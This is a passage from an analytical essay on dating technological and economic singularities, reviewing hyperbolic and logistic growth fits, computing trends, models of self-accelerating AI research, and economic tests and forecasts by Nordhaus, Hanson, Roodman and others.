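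Under hyperbolic growth, the choice of threshold hardly affects the forecast date. If t*, the date at which the curve becomes infinite, is 100 years away, the quantity will have grown a thousandfold after 99.9 years and a billionfold just over a month later. A millionfold error in the threshold therefore moves the date by about five weeks, compared with 20 doubling times under exponential growth, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating t*.

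The best-known t* comes from world population. In 1960 the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbola to population estimates for the years 1 to 1958 and got a t* of 2026.87. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, uses a rounded version, with t* at 2027 and C at 215 billion, that accounts for 99.6% of the variation in population between 1000 and 1970.

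The rounded formula gives 1 billion people in 1812, 2 billion in about 1920 and 4 billion in 1973, all within about eight years of the usual estimates. It gives 8 billion in 2000, but the world didn't reach that level until 2022. It gives 215 billion by the start of 2026, but there were only a little over 8 billion people on 13 November that year.

Population growth had followed the hyperbola closely for nineteen centuries, with no sign that it would stop, but it began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, little more than a decade after the article appeared. A common explanation for the earlier acceleration is that more people produce more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. This feedback stopped when richer societies had fewer children, even though technology kept improving.

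Korotayev defends the article by arguing that von Foerster and colleagues never expected an infinite population. He reads them as predicting that the old pattern of growth would soon end, which it did. This defense is fair, but it makes the forecast much weaker, because any real quantity that follows a hyperbola has to leave it before t*. That makes t* only the latest possible date for a break. Here the break came more than 50 years before t*.

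Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give a more general reason for caution. They model growth as the result of combining existing elements, and for population they count possible pairs of people, which increase with the square of the population. With continuous time, this model gives von Foerster's hyperbola, in which the population becomes infinite at a particular date, the singularity. No such date exists if the model moves forward in steps, because the population is finite at every step. Real populations also grow in steps, since a pregnancy takes nine months, while the hyperbola eventually requires the population to double within hours. Bellina and colleagues conclude that dates from such formulas need careful handling, because the continuous and stepwise versions differ most near the singularity.

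The explanation for the hyperbola is less convincing. The number of possible couples grows with the square of the population, but the number of births doesn't, since people don't have more children just because they have more potential partners.

### Dates from the history of change

The historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904, based partly on his estimate that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. A quantity that doubles every ten years never reaches infinity, so Adams also had to assume that the doubling time would shrink.

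Heylighen extrapolated a hyperbolic model of innovation to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the transition to a global brain.

Korotayev's date comes from two lists of turning points. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled one of 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used in *The Singularity Is Near*. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, independently compiled a list of about 20 from entirely different sources. Korotayev measured the pace of change at each milestone as one divided by the number of years to the next. The best fits were

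2.054 / (2029 − t) for Modis's list and 1.886 / (2027 − t) for Panov's

and each accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation. Korotayev admits to having had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their milestones. What changed his mind was that two independent lists gave almost the same equation, with nearly the same t* as von Foerster's.

The way people compile such lists could explain the agreement. In the first equation, the gap to the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029, which gives three or four milestones for every tenfold step towards the present. Someone who names a few events from the past ten billion years, a few from the past billion, a few from the past hundred million and so on will always get a hyperbola with a singularity near the date of the list. Two compilers with different sources can easily share this habit, since everyone knows more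 about recent events than distant ones.

The dates are also less stable than the close fits suggest. Panov's own method put the singularity of his list at 2004, and the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a similar exercise. Bellina and colleagues add that the match with population is misleading. The hyperbola for milestones describes the rate of events, while the one for population describes the total number of people, and in their model the two arise from different processes.

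Korotayev reads the singularity as a turning point after which change slows down, as population growth did. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago, so he doesn't expect anything explosive in the late 2020s. The same curve can therefore support a forecast of either runaway technology or a long slowdown, and choosing between them requires evidence beyond the fitted curve.

### Have computing's doubling times been shrinking?

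The evidence for acceleration is better for computing, where the data are measurements rather than lists of important events. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed six series that Koh and Magee had compiled and had each fitted with a single exponential. The series cover storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each measured with and without cost taken into account, and five of them start in the nineteenth century.

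Nagy and colleagues instead used a family of curves in which an exponential is one special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the level and pace of growth, and λ sets the shape. When λ is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year until it reaches zero at the singularity. At λ = −0.1, a doubling time of seven years would reach zero in about a century. Von Foerster's hyperbola has λ = −1. The analysis also allowed neighbouring errors to resemble each other, since treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty.

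In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant doubling time. But the estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

The six series also didn't show whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in a single jump. Two exponentials joined at a breakpoint scored slightly better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Kurzweil's preferred curve, a "double exponential" in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, scored worse than the hyperbolic curve on four of the six. These differences were too small to show which curve was best. The curves lie close together where there are data and diverge widely afterwards.

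If progress in computing sped up once, around the Second World War as Nordhaus found, a forecaster dating the transition can discard the older data and assume a constant doubling time since then. If it has been speeding up all along, even the most recent doubling time is too long for a forecast. The series end around 2004, so they barely cover the period after clock speeds stopped rising. Later measurements don't show steady acceleration either. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the decline in the cost of computing on ordinary processors slowed sharply after 2005 and again after 2015.

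### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the ratio x/(K − x), which compares the growth already achieved with the growth still to come, doubles at a constant rate all the way up. The wait until the curve reaches a threshold y is therefore

T = d × log2[ (y / (K − y)) / (x / (K − x)) ]

where x is the present level and d is the doubling time at the start of the curve. If the ceiling is far above the threshold, this is almost the same as the ordinary dating formula. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the quantity never gets there, so a forecaster needs to know K.

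The table shows why K is hard to estimate. All three quantities start at 1 and at first double every two years. One keeps growing exponentially, while the others level off at a million and 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 16 | 256 | 256 | 204 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 28 | 16,384 | 16,120 | 943 |
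| 40 | 1,048,576 | 512,000 | 999 |

After 12 years and nearly six doublings, the lowest curve is 6% below the exponential, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. The other logistic curve is still almost indistinguishable from the exponential after 28 years.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates that an exponential and the matching logistic curve differ by 15% when the quantity reaches 13% of its ceiling, a gap he considers too large for anyone to confuse the two. About three more doublings would then take the quantity to its ceiling if growth didn't slow, so a forecaster who waits for clear evidence of an S-curve will get it only near the end of the growth.

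A ceiling estimated from early data can be far off. Modis cites simulations in which it could be wrong by up to 75%, at 90% confidence, and that assumes the data follow a single logistic curve. His fits to world population show how much the ceiling can vary when they don't. An S-curve fitted to the years 0 to 2000 has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, while one fitted to 1900 to 2009 levels off at less than a hundredth of that. Depending on the years, either a hyperbola or one of two very different S-curves has fitted world population.

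Modis also argues that fast growth can't continue much further. In his examples of American oil production, transistors and population, each trend had begun to affect society seriously by the time it reached about 7 to 13% of its ceiling. If this is a general rule, any trend that already seriously affects society can grow at most about 14-fold.

The rule would exclude a 10^15-fold increase in storage, but computing has already broken it. Personal computers clearly mattered in 1997, when they performed about 100 MIPS, and today's are more than a thousand times as fast. Modis could reply that further S-curves took over in the meantime, but that would mean the rule's ceiling isn't the one that limits progress. His transistor example is weaker still, because he made the fitted curve level off by the late 2020s instead of estimating when the growth would end.

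In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) applies the same method to his milestones. He assumes that all of them were equally important, and that each added complexity in inverse proportion to the time before the next. A logistic curve fitted to the running total reaches its midpoint around 1990. The curve implies that complexity is now growing more slowly, with the next milestones due in about 2033 and 2078. An exponential fit implied five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but Modis says none of comparable importance occurred.

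The missing milestones are evidence against the exponential fit only if one accepts his judgement of what counts as a milestone. Someone who ranks large language models with the internet would add at least one. By his own account, the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, where the exponential is too high. The evidence for a peak in 1990 therefore depends heavily on that one value. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the same milestones with almost no error.

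### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The fits can't settle the question, so the causes of growth matter more. Rising clock rates were one of the main causes of past growth in computing, but clock rates stopped rising in the early 2000s.

Progress also takes more research than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly every two years over those four decades, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. The doubling time stayed steady because companies kept hiring more researchers. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last, and the eleventh would have taken about four times as long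 as the first.

Matching all DNA would also require an enormous amount of material. A 30-terabyte hard disk weighs about 700 grams. Storing 1.3 × 10^37 bytes would take more than 4 × 10^23 such disks, with a combined mass about that of the planet Mercury. If each drew five watts, they would need more than ten million times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

These figures rule out storing this much information on disks, but living things already hold it in less than 60 billion tonnes of DNA. A medium as compact as DNA would store about five billion times as much per tonne as today's disks, an improvement of about 32 doublings. So the forecast of a crossing in about a century depends on at least one radically new storage technology, and probably several.

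### Successive S-curves

As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil accepts such limits for each technology, which follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But he argues that its successor starts from what it achieved and climbs more steeply, so the whole sequence keeps growing exponentially.

The history of computing supports this argument. Nagy and colleagues' record of calculation speed covers mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and their storage record goes from punch cards to magnetic and optical disks. A single technology can also contain several waves. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, David Burg and Jesse Ausubel (2021) found that transistor density on Intel chips rose in six waves between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for at least three. Anyone who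 fitted a ceiling to an early wave would have seriously underestimated later densities.

A more recent handover may be under way from ordinary processors to AI chips. While the cost of computing on ordinary processors was falling very slowly, the performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling every 1.7 years. The handover is partial, since AI chips are much faster only for work they can do in parallel.

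Modis replies that a sequence of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both sequences levelled off, but there are only so many stable elements, and Italy needs only a limited number of railways. Nobody has established a comparable limit for computing that is close enough to affect a forecast of the next few decades.

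In Modis's model, the waves are longest in the middle of the larger curve and become shorter towards its end, so he treats shorter product life cycles as a sign of exhaustion. Kurzweil also expects shorter cycles but treats them as a sign of acceleration. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would have to look at how much each new technology adds, because later waves get smaller as well as shorter in Modis's model but only shorter in Kurzweil's.

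An exponential forecast assumes that each technology has a successor, that the successor is ready when the old technology reaches its limit, and that it has room for enough further doublings. A ten-year pause between two storage technologies would delay the DNA crossing by ten years. A forecaster who expects successive S-curves should therefore allow for several such pauses in a century.

### When progress speeds up its own research

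Rising research effort doesn't always imply a slowdown, because technology can also supply the effort. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study this possibility for AI software, starting from an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality and E is research effort. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is then faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower if β is greater. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find, which means that β is positive but doesn't show whether λ is greater than β.

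For illustration, Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a working paper by Chan and colleagues on automated AI research. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all of them together take 19 months.

Li and colleagues add chance by having improvements arrive at random moments, each multiplying A by the same factor. The higher A is, the sooner the next improvement is likely to come. They prove that randomness affects when the process reaches a singularity, but not whether it does. The singularity therefore has a range of possible dates, and the width of the range depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones.

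They also ask how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating growth from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial rate of improvements and how strong the acceleration would be.

| Gain from each improvement | Average time to singularity | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time until detection | Average time left |
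|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the date of the transition is fairly predictable, and an observer still has most of the time left when the acceleration becomes clear. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs nine doublings to see the acceleration and then has, on average, less than two months left.

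Real observers are in a worse position because they see product releases and test scores rather than individual improvements, and they don't know in advance how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues show that if the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is guaranteed to reveal it. They stress that the months in their examples aren't forecasts, partly because nobody knows how large a typical improvement is. In the chip data described earlier, one new generation brought most of the gain over three years, which resembles the large steps more than the small ones.

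Waiting for more data doesn't reduce the percentage uncertainty about the time left. Even for an observer who knows all the parameters, that percentage is the same at every stage. The range shrinks in months only because less time remains.

Delays can remove the singularity. Li and colleagues consider a case in which each improvement helps research only after a fixed time, for example because training a new model takes months. A then stays finite at every date, however short the delay. But growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and the same λ and β, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every six months. The quantity could therefore still pass a very high threshold within a few years.

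Uncertainty about λ and β widens the range far more than chance does. Li and colleagues try a spread of values based on one published estimate and find a 74% probability that growth accelerates at all. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Some of the possible values make the acceleration so weak that the average wait is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to arrive in every case included in the average.

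## Do fast doublings in technology transform the economy?

Even if AI software began to speed up its own improvement, the rest of the economy might not keep pace. Between 2000 and 2019, a technology that doubled every two years grew about 700-fold, while world output doubled once. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that world output grew so steadily between 1950 and 2003 that no single technology visibly affected it. Computers spread from a few laboratories to offices and homes in those years, so speed alone isn't enough for a technology to transform the economy.

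### Why output grows more slowly than computing

When one sector becomes more productive, total output grows by roughly that gain multiplied by the sector's share of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If it improved by 41% a year, doubling every two years, it would add about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. That contribution would shrink if software's share of spending fell as it got cheaper. Hanson gives the example of the personal computer, whose power per dollar doubled every couple of years while people writing documents on it noticed only small improvements.

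Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a long list of tasks and calculate output as

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential, and they call the tasks "weak links". The model is a softer version of the rule that the scarcest input determines output.

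Suppose tasks that account for a share s of income became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Output would grow by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is 1/(1 − s) when σ is 0.5. Infinitely good software would then make the US about 2% richer, roughly what it gains in a normal year. Infinite productivity in half the economy would double output, and in 90% of the economy would raise it tenfold. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

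Past growth also depended on giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. But if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 (the output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain) would not have happened. These figures are rough because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

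Adoption also takes time, partly because people have to change what they do. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a model of AI adoption, sets the economy's capacity to adjust at about 2.6% of the workforce a year in its reference case. At that pace, half the workforce would take 19 years to adjust. The paper also models half and twice that capacity, which would lengthen the time to 38 years or shorten it to 10.

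Hanson concludes that only an innovation that affects nearly everything could speed up the whole economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of US GDP when he wrote. Wages directly account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. If computers could do most of what workers do, the cost of adding a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and computing's short doubling time would then affect the whole economy.

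### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists can look for signs that fast doublings in technology have begun to transform the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) built a model in which cheap computing gradually replaces labour, and compared its predictions with economic data. He uses "singularity" to mean a large and lasting increase in the rate of economic growth.

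According to Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, the model assumes that the amount of labour is constant, that technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers, software and the like) is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, plentiful capital can make up for scarce labour. Capital's share of income rises, and since people can turn output into more capital but not more labour, growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

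The model leads to six tests. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, summarises the results.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | None: test failed |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | None: test failed |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its cost was falling slowly | None: test failed |
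| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | None: test failed |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year | About 100 years |
| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising | More than 100 years |

The two tests that passed therefore put a singularity about a century away or somewhat later. They don't make it likely, since the other four tests showed no sign of one.

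The estimate for capital's share extends a straight line to 100%, but the model itself implies a curve. In a model of this kind,

capital's share / labour's share = (effective capital / labour)^((σ−1)/σ)

where effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker has to double five times for the ratio of the shares to double once. At 10% a year, technology alone doubles effective capital every 7.3 years and the ratio every 36.

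According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If the remaining 47.3% all goes to capital, the ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise tenfold for capital's share to reach 90%. That would take 3.3 doublings, or about 120 years. Growth in capital per worker would shorten that time.

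If technology doubled effective capital every two years instead, the wait would be only about 33 years. But if σ were 1.1, each doubling of the ratio would take 11 doublings of effective capital instead of five. If σ were below 1, improvements in capital would reduce its share of income unless machines also took over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's estimate that σ is 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in general. The estimated wait of a century therefore depends on a value of σ that may be too high, and how easily capital substitutes for labour matters at least as much as how fast the technology improves.

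The tests could also miss a sudden change, because they look for gradual ones. Hanson thinks that one small improvement to machines already close to human ability could suddenly make them useful for a huge range of tasks. Trends in wages and capital would then give little warning. One participant in the online discussion also objects that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of recent data, but thinks the slow growth in productivity is real evidence against a singularity soon.

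### Hanson's growth modes

The economy has changed pace before, and Hanson has tried to date the next change from those earlier ones. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits a few exponentials to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. He treats each as a "growth mode" with its own doubling time, and adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier comparison. In the May 2000 revision, his preferred model gives these results:

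| Mode | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 16 | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | at least 9.2 so far | 2020 |

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry comes from the model rather than from measurement. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years. In the model, growth was this slow because the gradual changeover from farming to industry was still under way.

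Hanson assumes that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. If industry lasted as long as hunting or farming by that measure, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode should arrive in 2072. A simpler version of the model gives dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson writes that the next transition is either overdue or due by around 2075.

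The 2072 date also assumes that growth will keep speeding up. Industry had nearly seven doublings left in 2000. If each took 19 years, as the latest full doubling did, they would last until about 2130. That date is closer to a century from now, but it comes from a single comparison with the growth of brains, which isn't economic growth.

Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the changeover to industry at 2060 instead of 2020. It still got almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates, which is a serious weakness in a forecast of when something will happen.

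The doubling time of the next growth mode is also very uncertain. Hanson's preferred model suggests one to three weeks, because each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that the speed-up may be shrinking. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If the decline continued with a 15-fold speed-up next, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to one.

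Hanson became more cautious. In May 2000, he thought it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within the next century. In the abstract of his later version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear in that time.

In Hanson's model, a fast-growing technology could be an early sign of a transition, because a new growth mode can start long before it is large enough to affect total output. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Computing could be a similar sign. But Hanson also notes that most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the economy starts to limit them, and nobody in 1750 could have known that science would be an exception.

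### Roodman and Christiano on acceleration

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doesn't divide history into modes. His model of world output since 10,000 BC makes the growth rate depend on output itself:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

The constant δ allows for steady gains or losses, such as depreciation. B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and Roodman estimates it at 0.55. Without δ and the shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last. This growth is hyperbolic, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman's plainer account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of that date.

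That range covers random events and errors in fitting the model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. A check on past data suggests that the model is at least incomplete. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and simulated what would come next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break in the trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

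Since Roodman wrote, world output has fallen further behind a smooth path to infinity in 2047. On that path, it would have grown by about 70% between 2019 and 2026. US business output grew by about 20% in that time, and world output grew only slightly more.

Roodman thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests and could either grow explosively or collapse, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. The obvious objection is that US output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman answers that economists have no good explanation for this steadiness, because they get constant growth from their standard models only by assuming it. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but two hundred years of steady growth is still evidence of stability, even without an explanation.

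Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a less formal case in *Hyperbolic growth*. He lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 0:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Christiano argues that the slowdown since the 1970s is short compared with the acceleration before it, and that extending the trend of the last forty years indefinitely is at least as speculative as expecting the longer trend to return. He expects that within "a few doublings", which he puts at 20 to 80 years, the economy will be doubling every few years. He was writing around 2017, so this means between about 2037 and 2097. He doesn't identify what will restart the acceleration, although he thinks progress in computing, AI, robotics and energy is consistent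 with it.

### How much can the long record support?

There have been so few transitions that adding or removing a single case moves Hanson's dates by decades. He derives them from two earlier economic modes and one biological one. Hanson and Christiano both use output estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, so their forecasts aren't independent.

Much of the ancient data consists of rough estimates. De Long derived early output from population estimates by assuming a simple relationship between population growth and income. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of what a person needs to survive. When output doubles only every 900 years, overestimating it by a factor of two puts the economy 900 years ahead of where it was. An error of that size in the estimate for AD 0 could create or hide the acceleration at the start of Christiano's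 list. A contributor to the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a model of this kind, admitted that the data may be too poor for sophisticated mathematics to add much to ordinary argument.

The slowdown appears in the figures since 1950, which are much better than the earlier ones. A reader of Christiano's essay notes that world output grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings later. In earlier centuries, growth had nearly always been faster after three doublings. Another reader found that official statistics show a shorter doubling time after 1995 than Christiano's list does. Christiano had used a version of De Long's series that leaves out the value of new kinds of goods, because he thought it more comparable with ancient figures.

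Slow growth also tends to persist. A participant in the discussion of Nordhaus's paper estimates that allowing for this would delay Roodman's date of 2047 by at least 20 to 40 years. Faster population growth is unlikely to restart the acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines could replace human labour.

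The long record is therefore good evidence that growth rates can change a great deal, but it gives no reason to choose a date around 2130 over one around 2060. A more precise date has to come from evidence about what machines can do and how quickly the economy adopts them.

### AI and economic growth in 2026

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from almost none to a doubling of output every few years. O'Neill and colleagues turned several published studies into growth scenarios. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI would add only about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth for a decade. In a study by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises to 18% a year as machines take over all work within 20 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade.

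Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060.

| Forecast | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimates | 2.2% over the next decade | 32 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | 2.5% by 2075 | 28 years |
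| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computing | 13% by 2040 | 5.7 years |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% from 2045 | 4.2 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% by about 2030 | 2.6 years |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), whose author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, objects that automation arrives too late even in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. Both sides could accept the equation for weak links and still disagree about the date, because the equation doesn't determine how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. The history of automation is the best available guide to that, but past machines could do far fewer kinds of work.

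The latest US growth figure looks strong, but quarterly figures vary widely and can be revised after publication. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Quarterly growth had already swung between 0.1% and 4% in 2025, and the first estimate for the latest quarter was only 3.4%, almost a percentage point lower than the current one.

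Some of this growth comes from building AI systems rather than from using them. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its AI never makes anyone more productive. The direct boost is smaller than the spending because many of the chips are imported, and GDP excludes imports.

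Productivity is a better test of whether AI is changing how the economy works. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. Productivity doubles in about 30 years at 2.3% and in about 32 years at 2.2%. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from the slowdown that Nordhaus observed, without clearly rising above its long-run rate.

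Two other figures in the same release are consistent with a larger effect from AI. Productivity at non-financial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year, and labour's share of income fell to a record low, a fall that Nordhaus's model predicts. Other causes could explain both, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly. Real hourly pay rose by just 0.7%, which isn't the acceleration in wages that his model also requires.

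Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that economists and policymakers still expect large productivity gains from AI spending. Output statistics don't yet show a sustained acceleration, but they can't rule out one that has just begun. In O'Neill and colleagues' version of the Korinek and Suh scenario, growth rises by about 0.8 percentage points each year and passes 5% in 2030, which would be hard to miss. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth would change so gradually that ordinary fluctuations could hide it for decades.

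## How have past forecasts from growth curves fared?

Many older growth forecasts have already reached their target dates, so they can be checked. Forecasts of a measured quantity, such as the number of components on a chip, have often been accurate for ten or twenty years. Forecasts of consequences for the world, such as students learning mostly from remote teachers, have usually done worse. Hardly anyone has scored forecasts that looked fifty years ahead.

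### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on chips made since 1959. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, with one doubling a year. Moore extended the line ten years, from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, and the forecast came true. It was a bold forecast to make from six years of data. Under Farmer and Lafond's error formula, most of the expected error in a ten-year forecast from so little data comes from misjudging the trend.

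In 1975, with more data, Moore lengthened his predicted doubling time to two years. The new rate held for roughly four decades, judging by the transistor densities that Bloom and colleagues studied. Over forty years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of components by about a million, while doubling every year multiplies it by about a trillion. A 1975 forecast that kept the one-year doubling time, which had fit the previous ten years very well, would have been too high by a factor of about a million in 2015.

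Moore's forecast also had help from the chip industry, and few other growth curves have a whole industry working to sustain them. The engineer Dan Luu (2022) recalls in *Futurist predictions* that chip companies raced to beat an official industry roadmap indexed to Moore's law.

### Solar power and other energy technologies

Solar power is the clearest case of a simple trend beating official projections. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams of energy modellers had produced them. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

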